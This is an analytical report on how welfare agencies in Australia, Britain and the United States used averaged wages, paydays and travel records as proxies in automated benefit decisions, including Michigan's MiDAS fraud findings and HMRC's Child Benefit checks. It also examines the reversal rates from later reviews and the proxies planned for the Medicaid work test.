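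Estimates of its scale vary. According to Rudge and O'Donovan, DSS estimated that up to 1.7 million people were affected between September 2003 and December 2020, with debts of about $2.9 billion. In Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), Chaplin's lawyers estimate up to 3 million people and $4.4 billion, possibly because they count from an earlier date. Most of the debts were small and old, with a median of $330 and an average age of 19 years, according to the minister's statement.

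These totals include money that people actually owed. In the government's sampling, about 64% of debts involving employment income relied on apportionment, and recalculating those debts by payday reduced their total value by about 7%. The 7% figure compares one approximation with another, so it doesn't measure how wrong the debts were. It is also a net figure, so increases in some people's debts could have offset reductions in others'. Chaplin's debt fell by almost 12%.

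In November 2025, after the High Court had agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal but before the hearing, Parliament changed the law. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* made past apportionment valid retrospectively, with an express exception for Robodebt's averaging. It also gave officials a fixed order to follow when they make new decisions about wages from before December 2020:

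1. Count the wages in the benefit period in which the person earned them, if the available information identifies it.
2. Otherwise, if the information identifies the period that the pay covers, apportion the wages by day.
3. Otherwise, count them when the person received them.

The Act thus puts apportionment before the payday, whereas the High Court held that the old law went straight from the first step to the third. An official reassessing Chaplin's August payslip today would have to split the $473.55 into $202.95 and $270.60, although only the law has changed. The retrospective law does not make the old figures more accurate as estimates of what people earned in a fortnight.

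It may also leave some of their consequences uncorrected. Rudge and O'Donovan report that prosecutors identified 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts involved apportionment. The count covers only people with active court orders and leaves out the previous 15 years. The Act contains no procedure for reviewing their convictions.

People with affected debts can apply for a one-off payment of up to $600 for each eligible debt raised before 5 December 2025, according to *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* by Lye (2026), the head of DSS. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up all other claims against the government over apportionment. Rudge and O'Donovan explain that officials set the amounts, from $200 to $600, using the average difference in the sample between apportioned debts and the same debts calculated by payday. They noted that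 if the High Court rejected the payday method too, the government would be using one unlawful method to set compensation for another. The ruling removed that problem, but an average is a poor guide to any one person's loss. Chaplin's two debt figures differ by $105.82, less than the smallest payment, while someone with a very large debt could lose far more than $600.

### When officials should have averaged

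In Britain, officials made the opposite mistake with Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. They refused to average carers' earnings when the law allowed it. In 2025–26 the benefit paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole week's payment.

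Regulations from 1996 let officials average a carer's earnings if the earnings fluctuate and have changed more than once, or if the carer regularly has weeks without work. If the work follows a recognisable cycle, the average covers one full cycle. Otherwise it covers five weeks, or another period that would give a more accurate weekly figure.

Two invented carers who claim all year show how much depends on this choice. Each has a two-week cycle of work.

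| Earnings in alternate weeks | Average | Debt if each week counts separately | Debt if officials average the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150 and £230 | £190 | £2,165.80 | £0 |
| £100 and £300 | £200 | £2,165.80 | £4,331.60 |

Both carers exceed the limit in 26 weeks of the year. Averaging clears the first carer's debt but doubles the second's, so it is not always more generous.

The *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), which the government commissioned in December 2024, examined why so many carers had ended up in debt. Liz Sayce and her team held discussions with carers, interviewed staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), took evidence from charities, and compared the regulations with tribunal decisions, internal guidance and the letters carers received. She acknowledges that she heard more from carers who had problems than from those for whom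 the system worked. The testimony shows how people came to misunderstand the rules, but DWP's own data are therefore better evidence of how many had debts.

Those data show that from 2019 to 2024, DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five claimants who had paid work. It examined only about half of the alerts it received from the tax authority, so the true share could be considerably higher. In February 2025, about 86,900 people still owed money because they had earned over the limit.

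The official website told carers that DWP might average their earnings, but not over what period, and many assumed it would be a year. In practice, DWP rarely averaged earnings. Its 2020 guidance to staff set such narrow conditions that staff told Sayce they found a suitable case "once in a blue moon", or never. The team that handled the tax authority's alerts did not routinely average earnings before deciding that a carer had gone over the limit.

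Sayce traces the narrow approach to a 2012 tribunal decision. The judge said that an official should assess earnings as someone would have done at the time, without trying to guess the future. DWP took this to mean that it could average earnings only in advance, not after seeing how they had varied. In 2023 another judge held that there was no obvious bar to averaging earnings in retrospect. Soon afterwards, a tribunal averaged a carer's earnings over a whole year and found that she had not been overpaid.

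The regulations are part of the problem. They tell officials to find the more accurate average, but as a tribunal commissioner pointed out in 2003, an average over any period is accurate if the arithmetic is right, so the instruction doesn't identify which period to use. He thought there might be "no necessarily right answer". Two officials could therefore follow the regulations carefully and reach different results.

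DWP had a reason to be wary of averaging. The earnings limit is a proxy, which Sayce describes as a check on whether a carer is providing 35 hours of care. Someone who works very long shifts in one week may be unable to provide that care, even if they do no paid work the next week. On that view, averaging hides the weeks the limit is meant to catch. But the limit measures pay, so carers on higher wages reach it after fewer hours. At the minimum wage, £196 was about 16 hours' work, which with 35 hours of care makes 51 of the 168 hours in a week. Applying such a loose proxy strictly to every week makes it seem more precise than it is.

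### A penny over the limit

In the earlier hypothetical Australian example, each extra dollar of income reduced the benefit by 50 cents. Carer's Allowance had no such taper, so assigning a few pounds to the wrong period could create a debt many times larger. One carer told the consumer website MoneySavingExpert that DWP had asked for more than £10,000 after finding earnings just over the limit in several years, including one in which they exceeded it by an average of 48p a week.

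In the UK Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), ministers accepted that the guidance on averaging had been wrong since 2015, five years before the version that Sayce criticised. They corrected the guidance in 2025. DWP began reassessing old cases on 13 April 2026, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). It has £75 million for the work and expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund debts for around 25,000 carers.

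If that forecast is right, the correction will help at most about one in eight of the carers whose cases DWP reviews. The exercise covers only irregularly fluctuating earnings, and averaging doesn't help someone who earned too much in most weeks. The forecast does not measure past errors, and the results could change it. DWP expects the work to take up to three years, according to its agreement with the Scottish government, *Carer's Allowance Reassessment Exercise for People Resident in Scotland*.

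Data protection rules have required DWP to delete information about some of the older cases, so carers in those cases will have to come forward through an online form that DWP plans to open in late 2026. The minister Stephen Timms told an MP on 19 October that DWP nearly always had the information it needed for the other cases, and that carers in those cases did not need to do anything (Milne and Timms, 2026, *Carer's Allowance*).

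A week later, the government promised in HM Treasury's *Everyday fixes to make life easier for millions of Britons* (2026) to abolish the cliff edge. Lanyon (2026) explains in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* that from 2030–31 carers in England and Wales will lose £1 of the allowance for each £1 they earn over the limit. At the 2026–27 rates, a carer whose weekly pay rises from £204 to £204.01 earns an extra 52p a year but loses £4,495.40 of allowance, whereas with a taper the carer would lose only 52p of it.

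The taper will greatly reduce the cost of mistakes about timing, but it won't determine which week a wage belongs to. At today's rates, the allowance would start to fall at £204 and reach zero at £290.45. If a carer's earnings stay between those amounts, weekly and averaged figures would give the same total allowance over the year. If they cross either amount, the choice of period could still change the total.

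### Changing the rule to fit the record

A legislature can also avoid the inference by redefining the target as something the agency already has on record. Australia did this on 7 December 2020, when it began counting employment income by the date employers paid it. A payslip shows the date and the amount, so officials no longer need to know which days someone worked. Under that rule, Chaplin's missing roster would not have mattered. His lawyers argued in court that Parliament would not have needed to introduce a payday rule if the old law had already contained one.

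A record can't misstate the target when the two are the same, but the new target may serve the purpose of the benefit less well. Employers sometimes pay late or send several months' arrears at once, and the person then appears to have earned more that month. A health service worker told Sayce's review that a one-off bonus of £200 during the pandemic took them over the Carer's Allowance limit. DWP asked for about £300 back, even though nobody had made a mistake about when the money arrived.

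Universal Credit also relies on paydays, and a monthly assessment period could include two of them, as in the earlier example. The start date of each period depends on when the person claimed. The problem affected people whose payday fell close to the end of a period. If their employer paid them a day or two early to avoid a weekend, two paydays could fall in one period, leaving no wages in the next.

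The combined wages over the two periods were correct, but the total benefit was lower. Claimants with children could earn a certain amount in each period before their benefit began to fall. With an allowance of £200 and a reduction of 63p for each further pound, which are close to the rules of the time, two wages of £1,000 in separate periods reduce the benefit by 2 × 0.63 × £800 = £1,008. Both wages in one period reduce it by 0.63 × £1,800 = £1,134. The family loses £126 because it has no earnings in the other period to use that period's allowance. It also has to manage on a benefit that varies sharply from month to month.

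Four working single mothers, among them Danielle Johnson, challenged this, and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided their case, *Johnson*, in June 2020. The judges accepted that the regulations required DWP to count wages in the period in which claimants received them, and they did not object to this as a general rule. But they held that it was irrational for the government to have made no exception for people whose monthly payday clashed with their assessment period. The problem was known and predictable, affected many people, and recurred through no fault of theirs.

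In November 2020 the government amended the regulations so that officials could move one of the two wages into a neighbouring period. This restores one wage per period for people paid monthly. It doesn't help people paid every four weeks. They have 13 paydays a year but only 12 assessment periods, so in most years one period will contain two wages even if officials move them.

Sayce suggested giving carers some choice over the period instead, including a month or a full tax year. A year would match the tax record and suit someone with seasonal work. But DWP would have to pay the allowance all year before it knew whether the carer had stayed under the limit, and it worried that large debts could follow. That worry seems reasonable, since debts arose when Australia assessed family payments over a whole year. The government accepted the recommendation only in part. It promised to explain its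 averaging decisions more clearly, but officials will still choose the period.

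## Automated findings that were checked again: Michigan wages and British travel records

DWP's review of carers' debts will eventually show how many of its old decisions change when officials apply the averaging rules properly. Two other agencies have almost finished similar reviews. Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked more than 60,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) investigated 23,794 Child Benefit claims whose payments it had suspended because of travel records.

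Rechecking a whole batch of automated decisions produces a *reversal rate*, the share that reviewers overturned. This rate comes closer to measuring accuracy than an inquiry or a court case usually can, because the batch includes people who never complained. If reviewers also record their reasons, the results can show how many mistakes came from the proxy and how many from lost documents or faulty software. But reviewers often can't find out what really happened, and the rate then depends on whether they decide doubtful cases in the person's favor.

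### How a quarter's wages became a fraud finding

Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. People claimed unemployment benefits by the week, but some employers reported only each worker's total pay for the quarter. The agency spread that total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a roofer earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $7,800, which comes to $600 a week, so he appears to have worked throughout his claim and hidden it.

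When the records didn't match, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to a summary of a later appeal in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the state had asked for software that could decide cases this way without staff. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that managed the project, advised the agency to "prorate earnings" if the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, according to the same opinion. The judge called the prorated wages "falsified evidence". That is a harsh description of a correct total divided by 13 weeks, but the agency used the result as evidence of work in weeks it knew nothing about.

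The system thus used the quarterly total to infer both that someone had worked in a particular week and that they had lied about it. Robodebt's 10% penalty rested on a similar inference, but Michigan's penalty was four times the overpayment, the highest in the country. An alleged overpayment of $4,000 could become a bill for $20,000 before interest. The state collected such debts from wages and tax refunds, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article reprinted by Government Technology.

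The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes two claimants' experiences. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June and did not accept until September that he had been entitled to all his benefits. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he had stopped using after his benefits ended. He found out after the deadline for protesting had passed, and the agency took his tax refunds as well. It eventually repaid both men.

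Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who worked part-time and had to report her pay each week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she averaged her pay by halving each payment. The employer reported what she had actually earned in each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She spent a year and a half clearing her name, although comparing the two-week totals would have resolved the discrepancy.

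Some false findings had nothing to do with proxies. The Free Press found appeal rulings that described records lost in the move from the old mainframe, and faxed documents stored where MiDAS couldn't read them. The agency accused a landscaping worker, Robert Kester, of fraud even though he had correctly told it that he had quit his job. In cases like his, the agency already had the right information but the software didn't use it, whereas in the roofer's case the agency would have had to obtain weekly figures.

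### Two Michigan reviews, two reversal rates

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and that November the US Department of Labor formally found that they broke federal rules. In 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 findings that MiDAS had made with no staff involvement, and reversed about 93% of them. In 2017 it began reviewing roughly 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. By May it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

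The 93% figure became public in December 2016, and some reports soon applied it to cases it did not cover. The Associated Press (2017) correctly applied it to findings made by the computer. But Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applied it to more than 50,000 cases, and Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* (2019) reported that more than 90% of about 50,000 accusations were false. Fewer than half of those cases were in the batch that produced the figure.

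The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced the final results of its review in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic, 2016 | More than 20,000 | About 93% |
| Some staff involvement, 2017 (to May) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Fully automatic, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
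| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

The final rates imply about 44,100 reversals among 62,784 findings, or 70%. The announcement gives no reason why the fully automatic group had nearly doubled. If that group included every case from the 2016 batch, the agency must have reversed about three-quarters of the added cases. The total leaves out 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals, and it counts findings rather than people, some of whom had more than one.

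The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but their involvement may not explain the difference. MiDAS sent some cases to investigators and closed others itself, so the investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence. Many of them also worked from the same quarterly totals. As of May, the agency attributed 72% of the reversals in the batch with some staff involvement to averaging. In another 15% it had obtained new information from the claimant, and in 7.5% it considered documents that had arrived after the original decision. In 5% there had been no overpayment, and a hearings office had sent back the remaining 0.5%.

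### What a reversal proves

The Department of Labor had told Michigan to stop using averaged wages, so reviewers reversed findings based on them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't do. A reversal meant that the agency had no proof of work in the relevant weeks, and some of the people cleared may have been working.

In the May figures, averaging accounted for about 4,950 reversals, 34% of all the cases reviewed in that batch. If the reviewers were right about everyone else, the share of original findings that were false was roughly between 13%, if all of those claimants had committed fraud, and 47.5%, if none had. The true share is probably nearer 47.5%, because a check based on averages mostly flags people with uneven earnings. Even if it was 13%, the agency had accused thousands of people without evidence about the weeks in question.

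The reversals also don't show how many people owed nothing. A fraud finding required both an overpayment and intent to deceive, and the agency said in August that most of the people it had cleared were overpaid but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. The 72% figure is compatible with that statement because of the size of the groups. If averaging caused 72% of all the reversals among findings referred to an investigator, it caused about 7,200, or 16% of reversals overall. Neither announcement breaks down the causes for the fully automatic findings, so the 93% and 85% figures can't be used to measure the harm done by averaging.

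Refunds are an even poorer guide. The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed by May, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty. By August it was returning more than $20.8 million across both groups.

### Michigan in court

In February 2017, the agency settled a federal lawsuit that the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal charity, had helped bring. Under the term that dealt directly with the proxy, the agency agreed to obtain wage records that let it assign wages to a particular week, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to delay collection during appeals.

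Patti Jo Cahoo and others brought another federal case against the contractors and individual officials. In March 2021 the district judge allowed claims against two agency supervisors to continue, and found enough evidence that CSG and FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, had contributed to the harm. The supervisors won on appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The Sixth Circuit said that the four remaining claimants had been offered several protections before losing any benefits, and hadn't shown that the procedures broke clearly established law. The ruling concerned the officials' personal liability for those procedures, not whether the fraud findings were correct.

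In Bauserman's class action, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed that October to settle for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

Not all of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency counted in its review could claim a share of the money. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants had to act within six months of first losing property, which reduced the number eligible (State of Michigan, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, so the settlement covered only people with an automatic finding from whom the state first collected money on or after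 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023).

### From an airline booking to a life abroad

About 6.9 million British families receive Child Benefit, and they generally have to live in the UK to qualify. A parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so a family that emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving money for years. HMRC originally estimated the losses from such cases at £10 million to £30 million a year. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find these families.

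The records were mainly details that carriers send to the government before a journey, so they include passengers who then miss the flight or change their plans. Britain doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and data on arrivals weren't on the systems the Home Office used to share data. The Home Office therefore had to infer from passenger records that a claimant had been away for 12 weeks or more, and HMRC had to infer from the absence that the claimant might have moved abroad.

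Either inference can be wrong. The Detail reported on a mother who didn't board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and on a woman who was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to travel to Portugal. The matching used only flights, so a parent who flew to France and came home by ferry could also appear to have stayed there. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data were a starting point for enquiries and couldn't establish where anyone lived.

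HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 apparent long absences. After removing 79 cases, for reasons such as the claimant's death, experienced staff did a *payroll check*. They searched the wage reports that employers submit to the tax system for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. This removed another 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656, asked them to prove that they lived in the UK, and concluded that 2,245 were ineligible.

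Payroll data are also an imperfect proxy for residence. They don't cover self-employed people, and someone can live abroad while working for a British employer. But missing a flight doesn't affect whether someone appears on a payroll. Because the two records tend to fail for different reasons, checking one against the other catches mistakes that more travel data of the same kind would not.

### What changed in the 2025 rollout

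When HMRC began the full scheme in August 2025, the payroll check came at the end of the process instead of the start. Officials had moved it at a workshop in May because the experienced staff they had planned to use weren't available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. An internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks, and that no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole.

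The travel data now covered absences in the previous five years, whereas the pilot had covered only the previous 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence that ended before the child was born.

HMRC also sent a much longer letter to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It had 14 pages and 73 questions, because some people who move to Europe remain entitled under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU. HMRC hadn't tested the letter on claimants.

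By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. It said that a member of staff, not an automated system, made each decision to suspend. This is a weak safeguard if the staff member has little information besides the travel record.

The pilot had missed a gap in the data that affected Northern Ireland. Someone who lives there can fly abroad from Belfast, return to Dublin and drive home across an open land border. The Home Office would have a record of the departure but not of the return. Around 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland. Because the error comes from the open border, it would recur no matter how carefully the airlines kept their records.

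HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It brought back a simpler payroll check, restored 5,327 payments by mid-November and let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents.

### Why the rate fell from 54% to 38%

The audit office compared what had happened to every match that HMRC investigated, as of April 2026.

| Outcome | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
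|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Total | 4,183 | 23,794 |

HMRC's own figure for the pilot was 61%, because it counted only the enquiries it opened, which excluded people the payroll check had already removed. Comparing that with the rollout's 38% would exaggerate the fall, since the rollout's total includes people the check later removed. The National Audit Office therefore added those excluded people back to the pilot's total, which gives 54%.

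HMRC attributed the remaining difference to the telephone calls. If so, HMRC had made it easier for everyone to pass, including some who shouldn't have, and the travel data were no worse at finding people who had left. The audit office agreed that the calls had probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also said that the simpler payroll check was less robust than the original and tended to favour the claimant.

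This is plausible but hard to test with the published figures. Of the people not removed by a payroll check, 61% were ineligible in the pilot and 49% in the rollout, so a looser payroll check can't account for the whole gap. The telephone calls could explain the rest, and so could the five-year look-back, if it brought in more people who had been away and come home. But HMRC said the Home Office matched a similar share of claimants in both periods, which is evidence against a large influx of old absences. HMRC could settle much of the question by requesting documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone.

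The rate also changed a great deal while cases were open. The Detail reported that by the end of December 2025, HMRC had found more than 17,000 families to be claiming correctly and 1,019, or 4.3% of the total, to be claiming incorrectly. Four months later the ineligible share was 38%. HMRC could clear people quickly through payroll records or a call, but it didn't close most of the ineligible cases until January or February. Slow closures don't explain why the number of eligible families fell to 14,156, and the audit office doesn't reconcile its count with the earlier one.

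### When nobody replies

HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond. The published results don't show how many of the 9,010 ineligible claimants, or of the 2,245 in the pilot, had not responded. Some had presumably emigrated and never saw the letter. Others may have moved house within Britain or given up on the form. In 507 of the cases still open in April, HMRC had decided that the claimant was ineligible and then reopened the enquiry at the claimant's request.

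Michigan's reviewers treated missing evidence in the opposite way, clearing the claimant if an employer didn't send weekly wage figures. If they had upheld every finding that nobody disproved, as HMRC did, the reversal rate would have been much lower even though claimants' earnings were the same. HMRC would have reported fewer ineligible families if it had required positive proof of emigration. Comparing the 47.5% with the 38% therefore doesn't show which agency chose the better proxy.

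### Whether the travel data were worth using

The National Audit Office criticised HMRC for suspending payments to more eligible families than necessary, but said that HMRC "should not be deterred by this experience" from trying new ways to find fraud. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. It had expected £128 million in the first year. Before the rollout, it predicted savings of £14 for every £1 spent, far above the £3 that the government normally requires. It based that prediction on the pilot, which had kept the payroll check at the start.

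The auditors' view seems right if the data serve only to select cases for investigation. HMRC puts all fraud and error in Child Benefit at about 2% of spending, so a list on which at least 38% of people prove ineligible is a good place to look. But being on the list doesn't justify stopping someone's payments before asking them any questions. HMRC had expected eligible families to face a "small additional administrational burden", but some described a sudden loss of income and distress at having to hand over medical records or bank statements. HMRC paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people and pointed to the low number of complaints, but it couldn't say how long eligible families had gone without payments.

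In March 2026 HMRC restarted the scheme with a new procedure. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC again checks payroll records at the start, and the Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys when it matches travel records. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. It also shortened the forms and asks for two kinds of evidence of residence instead of four.

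At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week, with a separate team checking every case, and it raised the number to 100 in late April. It had left out all Northern Ireland travellers, but in April it brought back those going to places other than Ireland, because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. This suggests the problem was largely confined to Northern Ireland travellers going to Ireland.

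Neither Michigan nor HMRC checked people whom the data had not flagged, so the reversal rates don't measure missed cases. A Michigan claimant who concealed a job that never appeared in the wage records would not be in either batch. A family that moved to France by ferry in 2024 would not appear in the flight data. HMRC's pilot offered an unusual chance to estimate the number of such families because it began with a random sample. The Home Office returned no match for about 196,000 of the 200,000 claimants, and HMRC could have asked a few thousand of them where they lived.

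## Early results of the monthly work test in US Medicaid

Michigan's agency and HMRC searched their records for people who might not be entitled to their payments. From January 2027, US states will search similar records for evidence that people are entitled to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Adults whose records show enough work, or a good reason for not working, won't have to do anything. The others will have to send proof or lose coverage.

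Congress created the test in July 2025. It will apply in 43 states and the District of Columbia, mainly to adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Medicaid expansion Congress passed in 2010. According to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), supporters expect the test to lift people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, while opponents cite research that found earlier work requirements did not get more people into jobs.

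The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, published the detailed rules in June 2026 in its *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule*. Under the rule, a person passes for a month by doing 80 hours of work, community service or a work programme, or by studying at least half-time. People can also combine activities to reach 80 hours. A monthly income of $580, equal to 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, is also enough. The rule exempts, among others, pregnant women, parents of children under 14, people who care for someone disabled and people who are "medically frail".

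New applicants must pass the test for the month before they apply, and current enrollees must pass it for at least one month between renewals. States can require more months. If a state can't confirm from its records that someone passes or is exempt, it must send that person a notice and allow 30 days for a reply.

### Income in place of hours

Someone who earns $14.50 an hour passes after 40 hours, because Congress made an income of $580 sufficient by itself. But the $580 is a very loose measure of work. The full text of the rule (CMS, 2026) requires states to count income as they do when deciding whether someone is poor enough for Medicaid. That generally means the whole household's income, including some that doesn't come from work. A man who did no work all month can pass on his wife's wages. CMS considered counting only earnings but concluded that Medicaid law didn't allow it.

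States can also convert a smaller income into hours if they have no record of the hours. In CMS's example, a state can credit someone who has $380 in income for the month with 52 hours ($380 ÷ $7.25), and the person then needs another 28. If that person earns $15 an hour, they actually worked about 25 hours. The conversion rarely understates an employee's hours, because few employers are allowed to pay less than $7.25 an hour. It can understate hours for someone who is self-employed and had a bad month, or who works in exchange for a room.

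The records that states can check were mostly made for other purposes.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' quarterly wage reports | Each worker's pay over three months | Pay in each month, usually the hours, and self-employment |
| Tax returns | Income over a calendar year | Income in each month; by July, last January's income is 18 months old |
| Commercial payroll databases | Pay on each payday, sometimes with hours | Employers that don't take part, and often the latest few weeks |
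| College enrolment data | Whether a student is at least half-time | Some community colleges and vocational courses |
| Medical claims | Diagnoses and treatments that someone billed for | Untreated illness, and whether the patient can work |

None of these is likely to show that someone spends the week looking after a disabled neighbour, which CMS acknowledges.

### A quarter that passes and a month that fails

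Suppose two people apply for Medicaid in April in a state that tests one month, in this case March. Neither has any income besides wages.

| | January | February | March | Quarterly total | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitress | $1,200 | $900 | $0 | $2,100 | $700 |
| Warehouse packer | $0 | $0 | $900 | $900 | $300 |

If the state divides each total by three, the waitress meets the income requirement although she earned nothing in March. The packer earned well over $580 in March but appears to have earned only $300, or 41 hours' worth. He gets a notice and has to find his March payslip.

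CMS tells states to evaluate income for the month under review. It also lists quarterly wage data as a source for calculating hours, but the formula starts from "the income for the month", which a quarterly report doesn't contain. A state with no other data must either ask the applicant or assume how the pay was spread over the quarter. Michigan made such an assumption when it used quarterly wages to allege fraud.

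Quarterly totals work much better at renewal, when one month of sufficient wages is enough. If someone's wages for a quarter come to at least 3 × $580 = $1,740, at least one month must have reached $580. If the total is under $580, no month did. Totals in between are inconclusive. The waitress's report, which doesn't show whether she passed in March, would therefore show that she passed in some month of that quarter. If the state requires two months, even a total of $1,740 or more isn't proof, because all the wages could have come from a single month.

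Employers also file these reports only after the quarter has ended. When someone applies in late May, the month that counts is April, but employers won't report April's wages until July at the earliest. Until then, the state has wage data only from earlier quarters.

### Averages that the rule permits

CMS allows states to average income over a longer period when changes in income are reasonably predictable, and most states already use some version of this to decide who is poor enough for Medicaid. In one CMS example, a seasonal worker earns $1,500 a month from April to September and nothing for the rest of the year. If she applies in December, a state that averages over 12 months counts her November income as $750, and she passes the work test for a month in which she had no income. As with Carer's Allowance, the rules make the average the quantity that counts, so this isn't a proxy error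 in the legal sense.

Averaging income can also count against people. A worker who earns $1,000 a month for half the year and nothing for the other half averages $500 a month, so he falls below the $580 threshold even in the months when he earned $1,000. He would have to meet the test through his hours instead. CMS warns that some seasonal workers may fall below $580 in states that account for predictable decreases in income but not increases.

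In states that don't use this method, a seasonal worker can pass if their average monthly income over the preceding six months is high enough. CMS gives the example of the same woman applying in July. The state is reviewing June, so it averages her income from December to May, gets $500, and finds that she doesn't pass on this basis. But she earned $1,500 in June, so she would pass the ordinary monthly test.

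### Medical claims and the ability to work

To exempt someone as medically frail, a state must establish that the person has a qualifying condition, such as a serious illness, a disabling mental disorder or an addiction, and that the condition significantly impairs their ability to meet the work requirement. CMS requires states to check the past 12 months of medical claims for evidence before asking the person for anything.

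Claims are much better evidence that a person has a condition than that the condition limits their ability to work. A clinic enters a diagnosis code to explain what it is billing for. Two people with the same code for heart failure may differ greatly in how far they can walk, and one may have a desk job while the other lays roofs. The code can also be out of date, since someone treated 11 months ago may have recovered. CMS therefore advises states to combine diagnoses with other information, such as hospital stays, the severity of the condition or whether the person needs help with daily tasks. It also mentions algorithms that turn claims into a score and count everyone above a certain score as frail.

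Adding hospital stays and other treatment makes it more likely that the people a state exempts are seriously ill. But it also introduces the problem with using spending to measure need, and newly insured people will have few claims however ill they are. Bills also take time to reach the state. CMS recognises this and forbids states to treat missing claims, or a diagnosis that isn't on the state's list, as proof that someone isn't frail. States must give the person a chance to send other evidence.

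That protection weakens in 2028. Until then, states may accept a person's own statement. Afterwards, they can accept one only once while the person stays enrolled, and they will need claims or a clinician's document at the next renewal. In CMS's example, someone who declares an illness in February 2028 must have evidence on file by August. CMS believes this will "motivate individuals to access care". It may, but sick people who avoid doctors, perhaps because of their illness, will also find it harder to prove that they are sick.

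### Nebraska's first four months

Nebraska started the test early, on 1 May 2026 for new applicants and in the summer for people renewing. About 70,000 people there have coverage subject to the test. Before the launch, the state estimated that about 40% of them earned at least $580 a month and that 60% to 72% were probably already meeting the requirement, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. If both estimates are right, between a fifth and a third of enrollees were meeting it in ways that income records wouldn't show.

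Nebraska looks for a qualifying month in the 12 months before a renewal, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Work Requirements*. It automatically exempts people for frailty if their claims combine certain diagnoses with hospital stays or orders for medical equipment, Tradeoffs reported. Its list of qualifying medical codes is more than 300 pages long and came out a week before the launch. One patient advocate told Healthcare Dive that the list seemed to leave out codes for some cancers, heart failure and HIV.

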